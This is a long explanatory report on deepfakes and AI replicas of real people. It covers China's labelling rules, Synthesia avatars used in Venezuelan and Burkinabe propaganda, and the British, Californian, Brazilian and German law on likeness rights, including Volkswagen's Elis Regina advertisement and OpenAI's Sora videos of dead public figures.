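Since 1 September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated material. The company whose tool makes a video must put a visible notice on the opening frame and near the player, and must embed its name or code in the file's metadata. Platforms check uploads for that metadata. They label a video as AI-generated if they find it, as possibly AI-generated if they don't but the uploader says AI was used, and as suspected AI-generated if they detect only traces of AI. Users can get a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

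Labels of this kind had done little to help Loiek. Douyin marked some of her doubles as possibly AI-generated in early 2024, yet VOA found comments from viewers who clearly thought the woman was real. The newer system is stricter, but it depends on detecting AI-generated files whose makers have removed the metadata, and detection can fail badly. In the Canadian network, TikTok's own AI label appeared on only 4% of the videos made from real creators' footage, according to Steel.

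Even a perfect label would leave open whether anyone had authorised the video, as Shi and DiFranzo point out in Qiao's case.

Two newer sets of rules come closer to Loiek's situation. The first, on human-like AI services, took effect on 15 July 2026 (郭, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026). Its prohibitions include emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that the rules cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. They might therefore apply to a Natasha who chatted every night with lonely customers, but would not apply to one who read out a sales script.

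The second is a draft on "digital virtual humans", which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published on 3 April 2026. It would require separate consent before anyone used sensitive personal information to model a person, and deletion if the person withdrew consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures for Digital* (2026). An analysis on Mondaq adds that it would prohibit using digital humans for false promotion and would probably require a label throughout a video. CGTN reports that it would also prohibit infringing the privacy of the dead without their relatives' knowledge. The consultation closed on 6 May, and the measures were still a draft that summer.

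### The obstacles for a victim abroad

Loiek first had to find out that she had been cloned. Natasha's audience was in China and did not know Loiek, whose own audience was mostly elsewhere, so she depended on a stranger noticing. She then had to identify someone to hold liable. The Code helps a little, because a platform that receives proper notice of an infringement and fails to act in time becomes liable for the additional harm. This puts her in a better position than section 230 would in most of the United States. But she would have to send evidence about each post, in Chinese, to several companies, while the sellers could open new accounts in minutes. Xin Dai, a law professor at Peking University, told Diviggiano that "the volume is simply too large".

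A lawsuit would require a Chinese lawyer, notarised papers and probably a preliminary action to learn who ran the accounts. The likely award would not justify the cost. The Beijing court considered the market value of similar products when it set damages for Yin, who was a professional, whereas Loiek had never sold her voice or face. An order against one seller would also not bind the dozens of others.

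China's Civil Code might not apply to her claim. Under China's 2010 statute on cross-border disputes, courts apply the law of the place where a person habitually lives when that person's image is injured online. For a student in Philadelphia, that is probably Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's publicity statute protects a likeness that has commercial value developed through an investment of time, effort and money, but her channel was a few weeks old and had earned nothing. She could try a privacy claim instead. If the Chinese judge found American law too hard to establish, the court would apply the Civil Code.

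## Actors whose licensed avatars spoke for authoritarian governments

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor who has appeared in films such as *Prometheus*, agreed to be cloned, unlike Loiek. In 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most acting work and he had bills to pay, he signed a contract with Synthesia, a London company that sells AI presenters. According to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political*, the scope of the contract worried him enough that he contacted his agent, union and lawyers. Synthesia assured him that nobody would use his avatar for illegal or unsavoury purposes.

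Two years later, someone sent him a video in which his avatar, posing as a newsreader, claimed that the media had exaggerated Venezuela's economic troubles. "I'm literally the face of fake news," he told a reporter. He also said he felt dread and shame, as if he might have done something terrible himself.

The video seems to be one that VICE reported on in early 2023. It came from the YouTube channel House of News Español and had 270,000 views. Its blond presenter was Noah, an avatar Synthesia offered on a $30-a-month subscription. Minor pro-government personalities shared the channel's videos as favourable foreign press coverage, and state television hosts then played them straight from Twitter. Adrián González, whose organisation Cazadores de Fake News first drew attention to the videos, suspected an organised strategy but could not trace them to President Nicolás Maduro's government. In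 March 2023 YouTube suspended five accounts that had shared such material, according to The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023).

Other Synthesia avatars had already appeared in videos supporting Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022. The videos began circulating on WhatsApp and Facebook in January 2023. In one, a woman with an American accent introduced herself as Alisha, a pan-Africanist, and urged the Burkinabe people to support "the authorities of the transition". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1091* (2025) still lists the videos' source as unidentified.

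Mark Torres and Connor Yeates were two of the men whose faces appeared in the Burkina Faso videos, according to Digital Watch's *London-based company faces scrutiny for AI models misused in propaganda campaigns*. Torres, a London creative director, apparently first saw one of the clips when The Guardian interviewed him in 2024, more than a year after the videos appeared. Futurism quotes him as saying that he had "never felt so violated and vulnerable" and that "people will think I am involved in the coup". Synthesia had offered its models thousands of dollars for a day of filming. Dewhirst told The Guardian that he might have lost clients and the episode had badly damaged his mental health.

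### What Synthesia changed

Synthesia banned the users behind both sets of videos for breaking its rules but, according to the AI Incident Database, would not name the user responsible for the Burkina Faso videos. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, told VICE that the scripts for those videos contained no explicit language and that a moderator needed a deep understanding of the context to see the problem. He has a fair point, because a request to support "the authorities of the transition" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the authorities are soldiers who have just overthrown a government.

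Synthesia's rules prohibit misinformation and "news-like content", according to the encyclopedia article *Synthesia (company)*, and in February 2024 it announced that it had improved its detection of misuse. A ban on a format is much easier to enforce than a ban on falsehood, because a moderator can recognise a news bulletin without knowing whether its claims about Venezuela are true. The ban on news-like content should stop another House of News, but it might not stop another Alisha, who posed as an ordinary supporter rather than a newsreader.

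By 2025 Traoré's admirers no longer needed a company like Synthesia. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Propaganda for Burkina Faso Junta Leader* (2025) lists Beyoncé, R. Kelly and the Pope among the cloned celebrities promoting him. The Week's *Burkina Faso's misinformation war* adds Selena Gomez. None of them had licensed an avatar for this purpose, and no contract with an avatar company could have protected them.

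Experts cited by ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, think the makers of these later videos mainly wanted to earn money from material that millions of people share. If so, they used politics to attract an audience, as did the makers of the videos with Loiek's face.

The celebrity fakes also differed from the earlier ones in that they relied on viewers recognizing a face such as Beyoncé's. Viewers didn't know Torres, so he could pass for an independent foreigner who had come to admire the new government.

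### Agreeing to an avatar and agreeing to a script

Actors who license their likenesses for AI avatars can't read each script and refuse the job, as they could with an ordinary commercial. SpaceDaily reports that after about half a day's filming, the software can make the avatar say almost anything in any language. The actor has agreed to the filming and the avatar, but has not seen the thousands of scripts that follow and usually could not have imagined them.

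Dewhirst recalled wondering, as he read the contract, what anyone would want an avatar to say that they couldn't get a human to say. A client might use an avatar simply because it is cheap, but can also use it to deliver a script that a human presenter would have turned down.

Synthesia said in its defence that it explains its terms, technology and safeguards to actors before they start. A stronger version of this defence would be that adults are entitled to sell open-ended permission to use their likeness, and that part of the fee compensates them for not knowing how the buyer will use it. Models in stock photographs take a similar chance, and some end up advertising haemorrhoid cream. Actors also regularly speak lines they don't believe. And no company could offer cheap avatars if actors had to approve every video, including routine safety briefings.

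This seems right for safety briefings, and even for haemorrhoid cream. It is much less convincing for Dewhirst, who had asked about the risk of unsavoury uses and was assured that they would not happen. His fee seems unlikely to have included payment for a risk that the company had told him he wasn't taking. Torres may have received no such personal assurance, but by Synthesia's own account the Burkina Faso videos broke its rules, so the company had never offered to sell that use.

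Accepting the risk that something will happen is also different from consenting to it. Someone who lends out a car knows that the borrower might use it in a robbery, but has not agreed to the robbery, even if the lender has no claim against anyone for the damage. At most, then, the licence determines whether the actor or Synthesia bears the loss. Even on that question, Synthesia seems better placed to bear it, because it can check every script before the avatar speaks, while the actor cannot check any of them.

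The comparison with acting also fails because a theatre audience knows that the actor playing a dictator's spokesman is reciting someone else's words. But House of News presented Noah as a real journalist, and Alisha supposedly spoke for herself.

People do sometimes authorise commitments they will never see, as when a power of attorney lets one person sign contracts in another's name. But the attorney has to act in the other person's interests, and that person can normally cancel the power while still able to make decisions. Synthesia's customers had no duty to act in Dewhirst's interests. An avatar licence would come closer to truly authorising what the avatar says if it listed the permitted subjects and let the actor withdraw. An actor who knowingly agreed to political scripts of every kind, for a fee that reflected this, would be in much the same position as a paid spokesman who doesn't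 ask who his clients are. He would have little reason to complain that the video used him, though viewers could still complain that it deceived them.

### What English law offers

The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026, acknowledges that people in the UK have no general right to their own image. Victims have to rely on various other laws, most of which are poorly suited to Dewhirst's and Torres's cases.

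Passing off, which the Indian film stars also relied on, requires a claimant to prove goodwill or a reputation, a misrepresentation likely to mislead customers, and resulting damage. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), a radio station sent potential advertisers a brochure with a photograph of the Formula One driver Eddie Irvine, edited to replace the mobile phone he was holding with a radio bearing the station's name. The High Court held for the first time that a false endorsement could amount to passing off. The Court of Appeal later raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement.

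In *Fenty v Arcadia*, the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty, sued the owner of the clothes shop Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it. Topshop had permission from the photographer but not from her. The trial judge stressed in 2013 that even a famous person has no free-standing right in England to control the use of their image. She won because the picture came from a recent video shoot and Topshop had publicised its connections with her before, so many buyers would think she had approved the shirt. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015, though one of its judges thought the case was close to the borderline. Rihanna would probably have lost if the shirt had carried a clear notice that she had nothing to do with it.

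Dewhirst would have trouble with each part of the test. Viewers in Venezuela did not know him, so he had no reputation there for the video to exploit. The makers were promoting a government, not selling goods or services. He may have lost work because clients disliked the association, but not because customers bought something they wrongly thought he recommended. Beyoncé has the necessary reputation, but a tribute to a military ruler is not obviously a trade use either, unless she could show that the makers used her to sell something.

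Copyright and performers' rights help even less because, as in India, they do little against a new performance that copies no particular recording. The copyright in any film of Dewhirst would also belong at first to its producer and principal director. Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights* mentions two Dutch models, Rozanne Verduin and Yasmin Wijnaldum, who instead registered photographs of their faces as EU trade marks. In Britain, such a registration would protect only the particular picture, and only against use in the course of trade, so it would also do little against propaganda.

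Defamation law fits Torres's complaint that people will think he was involved in a coup better. In 1931 the House of Lords held that a chocolate company could have libelled the golfer Cyril Tolley by drawing him with one of its bars in his pocket, because people might think he had taken money for the advertisement, betraying his amateur status. Torres could argue similarly that the video portrays him as a mouthpiece for a junta. Since 2013, however, a claimant has had to prove that the publication caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Torres would need evidence that people who knew him had seen the video and thought less of him.

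A label would probably defeat the defamation claim. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a newspaper had printed pictures of the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* pasted onto near-naked bodies in pornographic poses. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had faked the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The House of Lords ruled that this was not defamatory, because an ordinary reader who read the whole article would know that the actors had not posed for the pictures.

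The contract might give Dewhirst a better claim, at least against Synthesia. He would have to show that the company's assurance was a binding promise and that it covered customers' conduct as well as its own. A court might decide that Synthesia had promised only to take reasonable care. He also could not easily sue the customer under the contract, because the customer never signed it. English law lets an outsider enforce a term in someone else's contract if the term was meant to benefit them, so an actor might be able to enforce the rules that Synthesia's customers accept. However, companies routinely exclude this right in their standard terms.

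### Data protection for the living

Data protection law covers a realistic avatar of a living person and does not require fame or trade. If a company relies on consent as its lawful ground, the UK General Data Protection Regulation sets a strict definition: a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, in wording quoted by the Labour MP Chi Onwurah in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*. "Specific" matters most here, because permission to create an avatar that will speak any script a subscriber types is about as unspecific as consent can be. A person can also withdraw consent at any time.

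A company can avoid some of this by relying on another ground. It might argue that it has to process the actor's data to perform its contract with him, or that it has a legitimate business interest in doing so. It would still have to treat him fairly and use the data only for compatible purposes. A propaganda broadcast does not seem compatible with a contract for corporate presenters. The customer who wrote the script probably has separate duties under the same law.

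If Dewhirst proved a breach, he could claim compensation for distress as well as lost work, and he could ask for his data to be deleted. This is the closest British law comes to giving people control over their own image, but he might have to sue an anonymous customer abroad, and a regulator with many other complaints may not pursue his. *Protect Performers*, a petition by the actors' union Equity on Megaphone UK, describes the enforcement of data protection and copyright rules as "completely lacking". A data protection claim would also end with Dewhirst's death.

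### California's answer to vague licences

California has tried to regulate the contract instead. AB 2602, in force since January 2025, applies to agreements for personal or professional services. It makes a digital replica clause unenforceable if the clause both lets a replica replace work the performer would otherwise have done in person and fails to describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. The clause still stands if a lawyer negotiated the replica rights for the performer and the performer signed clearly stated terms, or if a union agreement expressly deals with replicas.

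A clause allowing "any use in any medium" would probably be too vague, but "staff training and product demonstrations" would probably be specific enough. Dewhirst could not have used the law, because he signed with a London company and the law covers only new performances made since the start of 2025. But suppose an actor in Los Angeles signed a vague contract today, without a lawyer or a union agreement, and their avatar then appeared on Venezuelan television.

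A court would likely look at the clause as a whole, and a clause that supplies avatar presenters clearly replaces presenters' work. The company might argue that the avatar replaced no work in this case because the actor would never have agreed to speak for Maduro in person. Accepting that argument would give performers less protection the more strongly they objected to the work.

Winning this point would take away the company's defence that the actor had consented, but the actor would still need to sue under another law to get damages or have the video removed. In California that might be the right of publicity, though a political video is a difficult case even there. In England, an actor who escaped the licence would have only the patchwork of laws just described. AB 2602 also does little about a customer who breaks the rules of a specific licence. Its main benefit probably comes before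 the actor signs, because a company that wants an enforceable clause has a reason to tell the actor what the avatar will be for.

### Equity's campaign and the government's delay

In a statement made through Equity and quoted in International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm, Finds His Face Used*, Dewhirst asked for "cast iron safeguards" to stop the same thing happening to other actors. Equity has campaigned on the issue since. In 2025 British actors voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scans on set. On 30 September 2026, after the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised to tackle abusive and non-consensual images, Equity (2026) called on her to introduce personality rights for everyone, including non-performers.

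On 30 November the union published an open letter to Nandy making the same demand. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and Brian Cox were among those who signed. Equity counted more than 5,000 signatures from members, while *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) puts the total above 6,000. The letter says that "currently, there are no protections in place" against replicas. Data protection law applies to some replicas and criminal law covers fake intimate images, so the claim is overstated, but it describes Torres's position fairly well.

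Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) describes Equity's proposal, which would cover a person's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Professional performers would get a property right they could license for agreed uses and periods. Anyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution.

The property right would fill the gap in Dewhirst's contract by letting him sue a customer who went beyond the agreed uses. The right to object to false attribution fits Torres's case even better, because it requires neither fame nor a sale. But an actor could not use either right to identify an anonymous customer. Equity has also struggled to win control over replicas by bargaining. Its members were voting that day on an agreement with the producers' association Pact that includes protections for digital replicas, but the union had failed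 to secure a safeguard on deleting them.

The government has acknowledged much of the problem. In its March report it wrote that people now often face imitations that "undermine their dignity and reputation" without breaking any existing law. It promised to explore stronger commercial protections and a possible right to personality, but committed to neither. It had planned to consult the public on replicas in summer 2026. By 13 October the consultation had not begun, and Caroline Dinenage, chair of the parliamentary committee on culture and media, asked for a date in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). When the actors' letter appeared, Nandy's department replied that it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and that the consultation would start before the end of the year.

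## Dead performers in advertisements their heirs approved

The Brazilian singer Elis Regina appeared in a Volkswagen advertisement in July 2023, though she had died in January 1982, aged 36. Unlike Dan Dewhirst, who at least signed a contract for his avatar, she could not consent, so her three children agreed on her behalf.

The two-minute film celebrated Volkswagen's seventy years in Brazil. Elis Regina's daughter Maria Rita, also a well-known singer, drives the new electric version of the Kombi van along a desert highway. She sings the opening of "Como Nossos Pais" ("Like Our Parents"), which her mother released in 1976. Elis Regina pulls alongside in an old Kombi and continues the song from where her daughter stopped. Maria Rita was four when her mother died, and they had never performed a song together.

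In Volkswagen's advertisement, a stand-in played Elis Regina and copied her mannerisms, and the production team used AI to replace the stand-in's face with the singer's. The team trained its model on footage and photographs of Regina, according to LBBOnline's *Volkswagen Uses AI to Reunite Brazilian Singer Elis Regina with Her Daughter* (2023). The advertising agency, AlmapBBDO, then corrected the colour and lighting of each frame. The voice is from Regina's own recording, which the agency says it left unaltered. Its creative director, Rodrigo Almeida, told Wright (2023) that "we were careful to never put words in [her] mouth".

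Advertisers have used dead stars' likenesses with their heirs' approval since at least 1997, when a Dirt Devil commercial showed Fred Astaire dancing with a vacuum cleaner with his widow's permission. A 2013 Galaxy chocolate commercial showed Audrey Hepburn with her sons' permission.

Many Brazilians loved the Volkswagen film. The president's wife wrote that it made her cry at seven in the morning, and the agency counted more than 50 million views. Other viewers were angry, mainly because of what Volkswagen had done while Elis Regina was alive.

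### Volkswagen and the dictatorship

Elis Regina was an outspoken critic of the military regime that governed Brazil from 1964 to 1985, and her 1979 recording of "O Bêbado e a Equilibrista" became an anthem of the campaign to let political exiles come home. In 2017 Christopher Kopper, a historian commissioned by Volkswagen, concluded that security staff at the company's Brazilian factory had cooperated with the regime's political police.

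When Volkswagen settled with Brazilian prosecutors in 2020, it also agreed to donate R$16.8 million for former workers who had suffered human rights violations during the dictatorship, or for their successors, according to the federal prosecution service (Ministério Público Federal, 2021). The trade unions and other groups whose complaint had started the inquiry asked the prosecutors to reconsider the settlement.

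Creative Bloq reports that some critics think Elis Regina would have been appalled by the advertisement. That is a guess, but there is some evidence for it in her life. In 1972 she sang at an army event, reportedly under pressure, and the left-wing cartoonist Henfil drew her in his cemetery for people he thought had sold out to the regime. So she knew what it was like to have a performance treated as support for people she opposed. But the carmaker was not the junta and had paid compensation, so she might have thought the matter closed by 2023.

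The song complicates Almeida's defence. Its writer, Belchior, lamented in it that his generation had fought for change and still lived like its parents. Volkswagen took the campaign's slogan, "the new always comes", from the same lyrics and set the song to a montage of its old and new models. Elis Regina sings words she sang in life, but they now accompany a fond history of the company. Silva and Massaia (2025), in *Análise semiótica do uso de inteligência artificial na propaganda de aniversário*, argue that the campaign creates affectionate memories while hiding the brand's connection with the dictatorship.

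### What CONAR decided

Consumers complained to CONAR, a private body that the advertising industry set up in 1980 to enforce its own code. It can recommend that an advertiser change or withdraw an advertisement, but it is not a court. On 22 August 2023 one of its chambers considered whether the film had treated the singer respectfully and whether Volkswagen should have told viewers it had used AI.

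The members unanimously rejected the complaint about respect because, according to França Netto, Santos and Pimentel in *O desafio da regulação das deep fakes*, Elis Regina's heirs had consented and the film showed her doing something she did in life. Their consent suggests that Volkswagen asked the right people, but it doesn't show that the film respected her, because heirs can agree to something disrespectful. The second reason is at least about her, but it depends on a generous description of the film. Although she sang, França Netto and colleagues object that there is no record of her singing in a Volkswagen for an advertisement.

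CONAR's code encourages people to mix these two questions. Article 34 condemns advertisements that use living people without their prior consent. For the dead, it condemns advertisements that offend the religious convictions or other sensibilities of their descendants and others connected with them. The code also has a general rule against disrespect for human dignity, but the specific rule about dead people protects the survivors, so a complaint under it has little basis if the children are happy with the advertisement.

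The members voted 13 to 7 to close the complaint about disclosure too, reasoning that the use of AI was obvious. Volkswagen had argued that its target audience was older people interested in cars, and Almeida similarly said that Brazilians knew Elis Regina was dead. Alves and Gomes (2024), in *Inteligência Artificial na publicidade*, found no notice about AI in the film or its YouTube description, and thought younger viewers might be confused.

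The minority seems to have had the better argument. A viewer can know that a singer is dead and still take the pictures for old film. An early 1990s advertisement for Brahma beer used real footage of the dead poet Vinícius de Moraes to bring him together with his songwriting partner Tom Jobim. Someone who remembered it could reasonably suppose that Elis Regina had once been filmed driving a Kombi, perhaps even for Volkswagen, and a label would have corrected that mistake.

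### What Brazil's Civil Code lets relatives do

Brazil's Civil Code bars the transfer of personality rights except where a statute allows it. Under article 20, a person can stop others from using their image without their authorisation if the use is commercial or harms their honour or reputation. If the person has died, their spouse, parents or other ancestors, or descendants can ask for this protection. Article 12 lets a wider group of relatives, including siblings and first cousins, act against violations of a dead person's personality rights in general.

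These articles let relatives object, but neither expressly lets them sell permission. Volkswagen and its agency relied on both to argue that heirs are the proper people to manage a dead person's image, but acknowledged that no Brazilian rule expressly passes these rights to heirs. They also argued that the consumers who complained had no standing, because only the heirs could question the use of her image.

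In practice, the gap makes little difference when the family agrees. The children are unlikely to sue an advertiser who has their consent, so their power to object works much like a right to license. But the Code does not specify what should happen if one child consents and another refuses. It also gives fans and political allies no claim, even if they have better evidence of what the dead person believed.

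Relatives have less control over books. In 2015 Brazil's Supreme Court held that biographers do not need permission from their subjects or from a dead subject's family. Elis Regina's eldest son, the music producer João Marcelo Bôscoli, defended the advertisement by comparing it to biographies, cartoons and impersonations. França Netto and colleagues call the comparison unfounded, and it does leave out the difference between describing a singer and making her appear to perform.

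Several bills would fill the gap. One, introduced by Senator Rodrigo Cunha after the film came out, deals specifically with AI images and recordings of dead people. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025) lists another, Bill 4/25, which would revise the Civil Code on many subjects, including AI. Its draft would require the heirs' consent for an AI image of a dead person and would separately require makers to avoid uses contrary to how that person thought and behaved in life. CONAR's first reason would not have been enough under that rule.

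### Whether the children should decide

Somebody has to decide, and the usual argument for letting the heirs do it is that everyone else is worse placed. They knew the person, which is de Ruiter's reason for consulting them. They would also have to live with a humiliating portrayal, which gives them a reason to refuse that a film studio or a government office lacks. It also seems presumptuous for strangers to tell a family that they understand its mother better.

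Almeida says the agency approached Maria Rita and her brothers, João Marcelo and Pedro, before it presented the idea to Volkswagen, and that the idea moved all three.

But João Marcelo was eleven when his mother died, Pedro was six and Maria Rita was four. They never got to talk to her as adults about politics or which companies she would work for. They have family stories, her papers and forty years of living with her legacy, which is much more than most critics have. Like her biographers, though, they had to rely largely on other people's memories to infer whether she would have advertised for Volkswagen.

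The heirs also had interests of their own. As with the vegan campaigner's children, approval is weaker evidence when heirs are paid only if they say yes. They can also benefit beyond the fee. Bôscoli said on a podcast that in 24 hours his mother's work had reached the audience it would normally reach in about 23 or 24 days, including people who might never have listened to her. Whoever receives income from her recordings gains from that. A singer may also want that audience for her music, so it is a reason both to doubt the heirs' approval and to trust it. Maria Rita had a further reason to agree, because she was the film's other star and called the duet a dream come true.

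The film gives the impression that the children did not act from greed, and none of this shows otherwise. But conflicts of interest are usually a legal concern when one person makes decisions for another. For example, even an honest trustee generally needs someone else's approval to buy property from the trust.

The film also combined two requests, one for a duet and one for an advertisement. Elis Regina might well have been glad to sing with her grown-up daughter, and her children are good judges of that. Whether she would have done it for Volkswagen is a separate question. A family offered the duet only as part of an advertisement could easily let its answer to the first question decide the second.

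Arbel and Lopez would require the dead person's own explicit consent for a commercial use. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also rule out nearly every performer who died before anyone had heard of deepfakes. A less strict rule would require both the heirs' consent and some evidence from the person's own life. The duet itself is easy to defend by that standard, but Volkswagen's part in it is much harder to defend.

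### How German law divides the matter

German courts have separated these issues over several decades, starting with a case about a novel. Klaus Mann published *Mephisto* in exile in 1936. Its main character is an actor who betrays his political convictions to make a career under the Nazis, and Mann modelled him on his former brother-in-law, Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son obtained a ban on a new edition, and the publisher took the case to the Constitutional Court.

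The judges had to decide which constitutional rights a dead man could still have. The Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 30, 173* (1971) held that the state's duty to protect human dignity, under article 1, does not end at death, because it would be inconsistent to call dignity inviolable and then let anyone degrade a person who had died. Article 2, which protects the free development of one's personality, works differently. Only a living person can develop a personality, so that right ends. (The judges divided evenly on whether the lower courts had given enough weight to artistic freedom, and the ban therefore stood.)

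Deciding which products to promote is a matter of self-determination, which belongs mainly to the part of a person's legal protection that ends at death. Protection against being belittled or denigrated survives. On the reasoning in *Mephisto* alone, a company could therefore put a dead singer in a dignified advertisement even if everyone knew she would have refused.

In 1999, the BGH let Marlene Dietrich's daughter claim compensation, ruling that heirs inherit the commercial part of the personality right. It reasoned that an order to stop is of little use against a campaign that has already finished. But it added that the heirs' power comes from the dead person, so they cannot use it against that person's express or presumed wishes.

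The court also held that the heirs' consent may not be enough. To use a dead person's picture commercially within the ten-year period, an advertiser needs consent from both the heirs and the close relatives, who may be different people if, for example, an actress leaves everything to a foundation. Whoever is entitled to defend the dead person's dignity can also act against a degrading use, even if the heirs have approved it. Dietrich's daughter held all these positions, so the court did not have to resolve a conflict between them.

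The Constitutional Court let this approach stand in 2006. According to the legal newsletter IRIS, the court found no constitutional objection to heirs inheriting the commercial part, but said the constitution itself does not protect the dead from commercial exploitation unless it violates their dignity.

Later that year the BGH limited the commercial part to ten years. The heirs of the actor Klaus Kinski, who died in 1991, had objected to exhibition organisers using the web address kinski-klaus.de. Krohn (2007) explains in *Domains Named After Deceased Famous People* that the court borrowed the ten-year period from the rule on portraits. The court thought that the need for protection declines with time and that the public has a legitimate interest in discussing famous lives without heirs controlling the discussion.

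| Protection after death | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value of the likeness | The heirs | Ten years | An order to stop, and compensation |
| Consent to publishing a portrait | Close relatives | Ten years | An order to stop |
| Dignity | Close relatives, or someone the dead person appointed | No fixed period, though it fades | An order to stop |

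### The Elis Regina film under German rules

Suppose Volkswagen had made the same film in Germany, about a German singer with the same life, dates and family.

The singer's AI face would count as her picture, because in the Dietrich case the BGH defined a picture as any portrayal that makes a person's appearance recognisable to others, however it is produced. Obtaining the replica from a supplier does not help the advertiser. The IPKat (2025) reports that Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, successfully sued a YouTuber in Berlin over an AI imitation of his voice. The YouTuber, whose right-leaning channel had an online shop, argued that he had bought the AI voice and could use it for satire. Unlike the singer, who has been dead for 41 years, Lehmann was alive.

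Both ten-year periods would have ended in January 1992. After that, Volkswagen would have needed neither the heirs' consent as owners of the commercial part nor the children's consent to publish her portrait. It could have gone ahead without the conversation that the Brazilian agency had first. The duty to respect her presumed wishes would also have ended, because the BGH had attached it to the heirs' commercial powers, which would have expired.

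The remaining objection would be dignity, but courts set the threshold high, and successful claims tend to involve a serious distortion of someone's life. The law firm Zeller & Seyfert describes one such case, in which its client, a daughter in Frankfurt, stopped the defendant from alleging a sexual relationship between her late mother and a concentration camp guard. A warm film in which a singer performs her best-known song is far from that kind of distortion.

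The critics' best argument would probably come from a 1989 case about forged paintings, in which the BGH held that the painter Emil Nolde, who had died in 1956, was still protected against fakes that carried his signature. The more than thirty years since his death mattered less because people still knew his work. Elis Regina is also still famous, which is why Volkswagen wanted her, and the critics could say that the film attributes to her a performance she never gave for a company she had reason to despise. Volkswagen would answer that her voice, unlike the signatures on the fakes, is real and that the film attributes no political opinion to her, and a German court would probably accept that answer.

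Even if the argument were good, the people entitled to sue in defense of her dignity would normally be her children, who approved the film. Fans could not sue in their place.

If she had died in 2015, eight years before the film, Volkswagen would have needed her children's consent as heirs and as relatives, and a son who disliked the company could probably have stopped the project. The heirs would also have had to follow her presumed wishes. Her political record would have counted against the film, the chance to sing with her daughter would have counted in its favour, and a judge could reasonably have decided either way.

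But if all three children agreed, as they did in Brazil, it is hard to see who would bring the case to court. The BGH did recognise, however, that a person can appoint someone other than a relative to defend her after death. A performer who cares what she advertises would have to name that person while alive, and would be wise to choose someone who receives no share of the fees.

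## Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead people in OpenAI's Sora

Elis Regina's children had a say in Volkswagen's film, but when OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, users could put famous dead people into videos without asking anyone.

Living people had more control. A user of the Sora app could record a short clip of their face and voice, and the model could place them in any scene. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI promised that only that user would decide who else could use this "character", or cameo, and that the user could remove any video containing it. OpenAI also blocked videos of real people who had not consented in this way, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). The card has no rule for the dead. Its safety tests covered nudity, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, but not the treatment of the dead.

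*Zelda Williams says 'stop sending me AI videos of Dad'* (Smith, 2025) reports that OpenAI told PCMag it allowed videos of "historical figures". Users quickly made many. Fortune (2025) describes videos of the rapper Tupac Shakur living in Cuba and the wildlife presenter Steve Irwin stabbing the stingray that killed him. Other clips showed Malcolm X making crude jokes and talking about defecating on himself. Videos also showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police, according to The Public's Radio. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* mentions one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

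On 6 October Zelda Williams, the daughter of Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. She wrote that they were "NOT what he'd want", and that their makers were turning human lives into "over-processed hotdogs". King's daughter Bernice agreed and asked people to stop sending videos of her father too. Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz asked why the developers weren't showing the care they would want for their own families.

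OpenAI first said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to stop using the figures' likenesses, but it would not say how recent a death had to be, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). King had been dead for 57 years, but OpenAI paused all videos of him on 16 October at his estate's request. Their joint statement, printed in TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, extended the opt-out to other estates and dropped the word "recently".

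The app lasted another six months. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app, and shut it down on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that other companies could build into their software. In a statement reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to focus, that demand for computing power was growing, and that the Sora team would work on simulating the world for robotics. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), the restrictions on celebrity likenesses had made the app somewhat less popular, but nobody has shown that the dispute over the dead caused the closure.

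### Opting out and opting in

Under the October policy, Sora would generate videos of a famous dead person until someone with authority objected, whereas an opt-in policy would have required their permission first.

OpenAI defended its choice by citing "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but said in the same sentence that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control". If they should have control, it seems they should learn about a video before strangers share it. Futurism quotes a user who rudely told OpenAI to ask for consent first.

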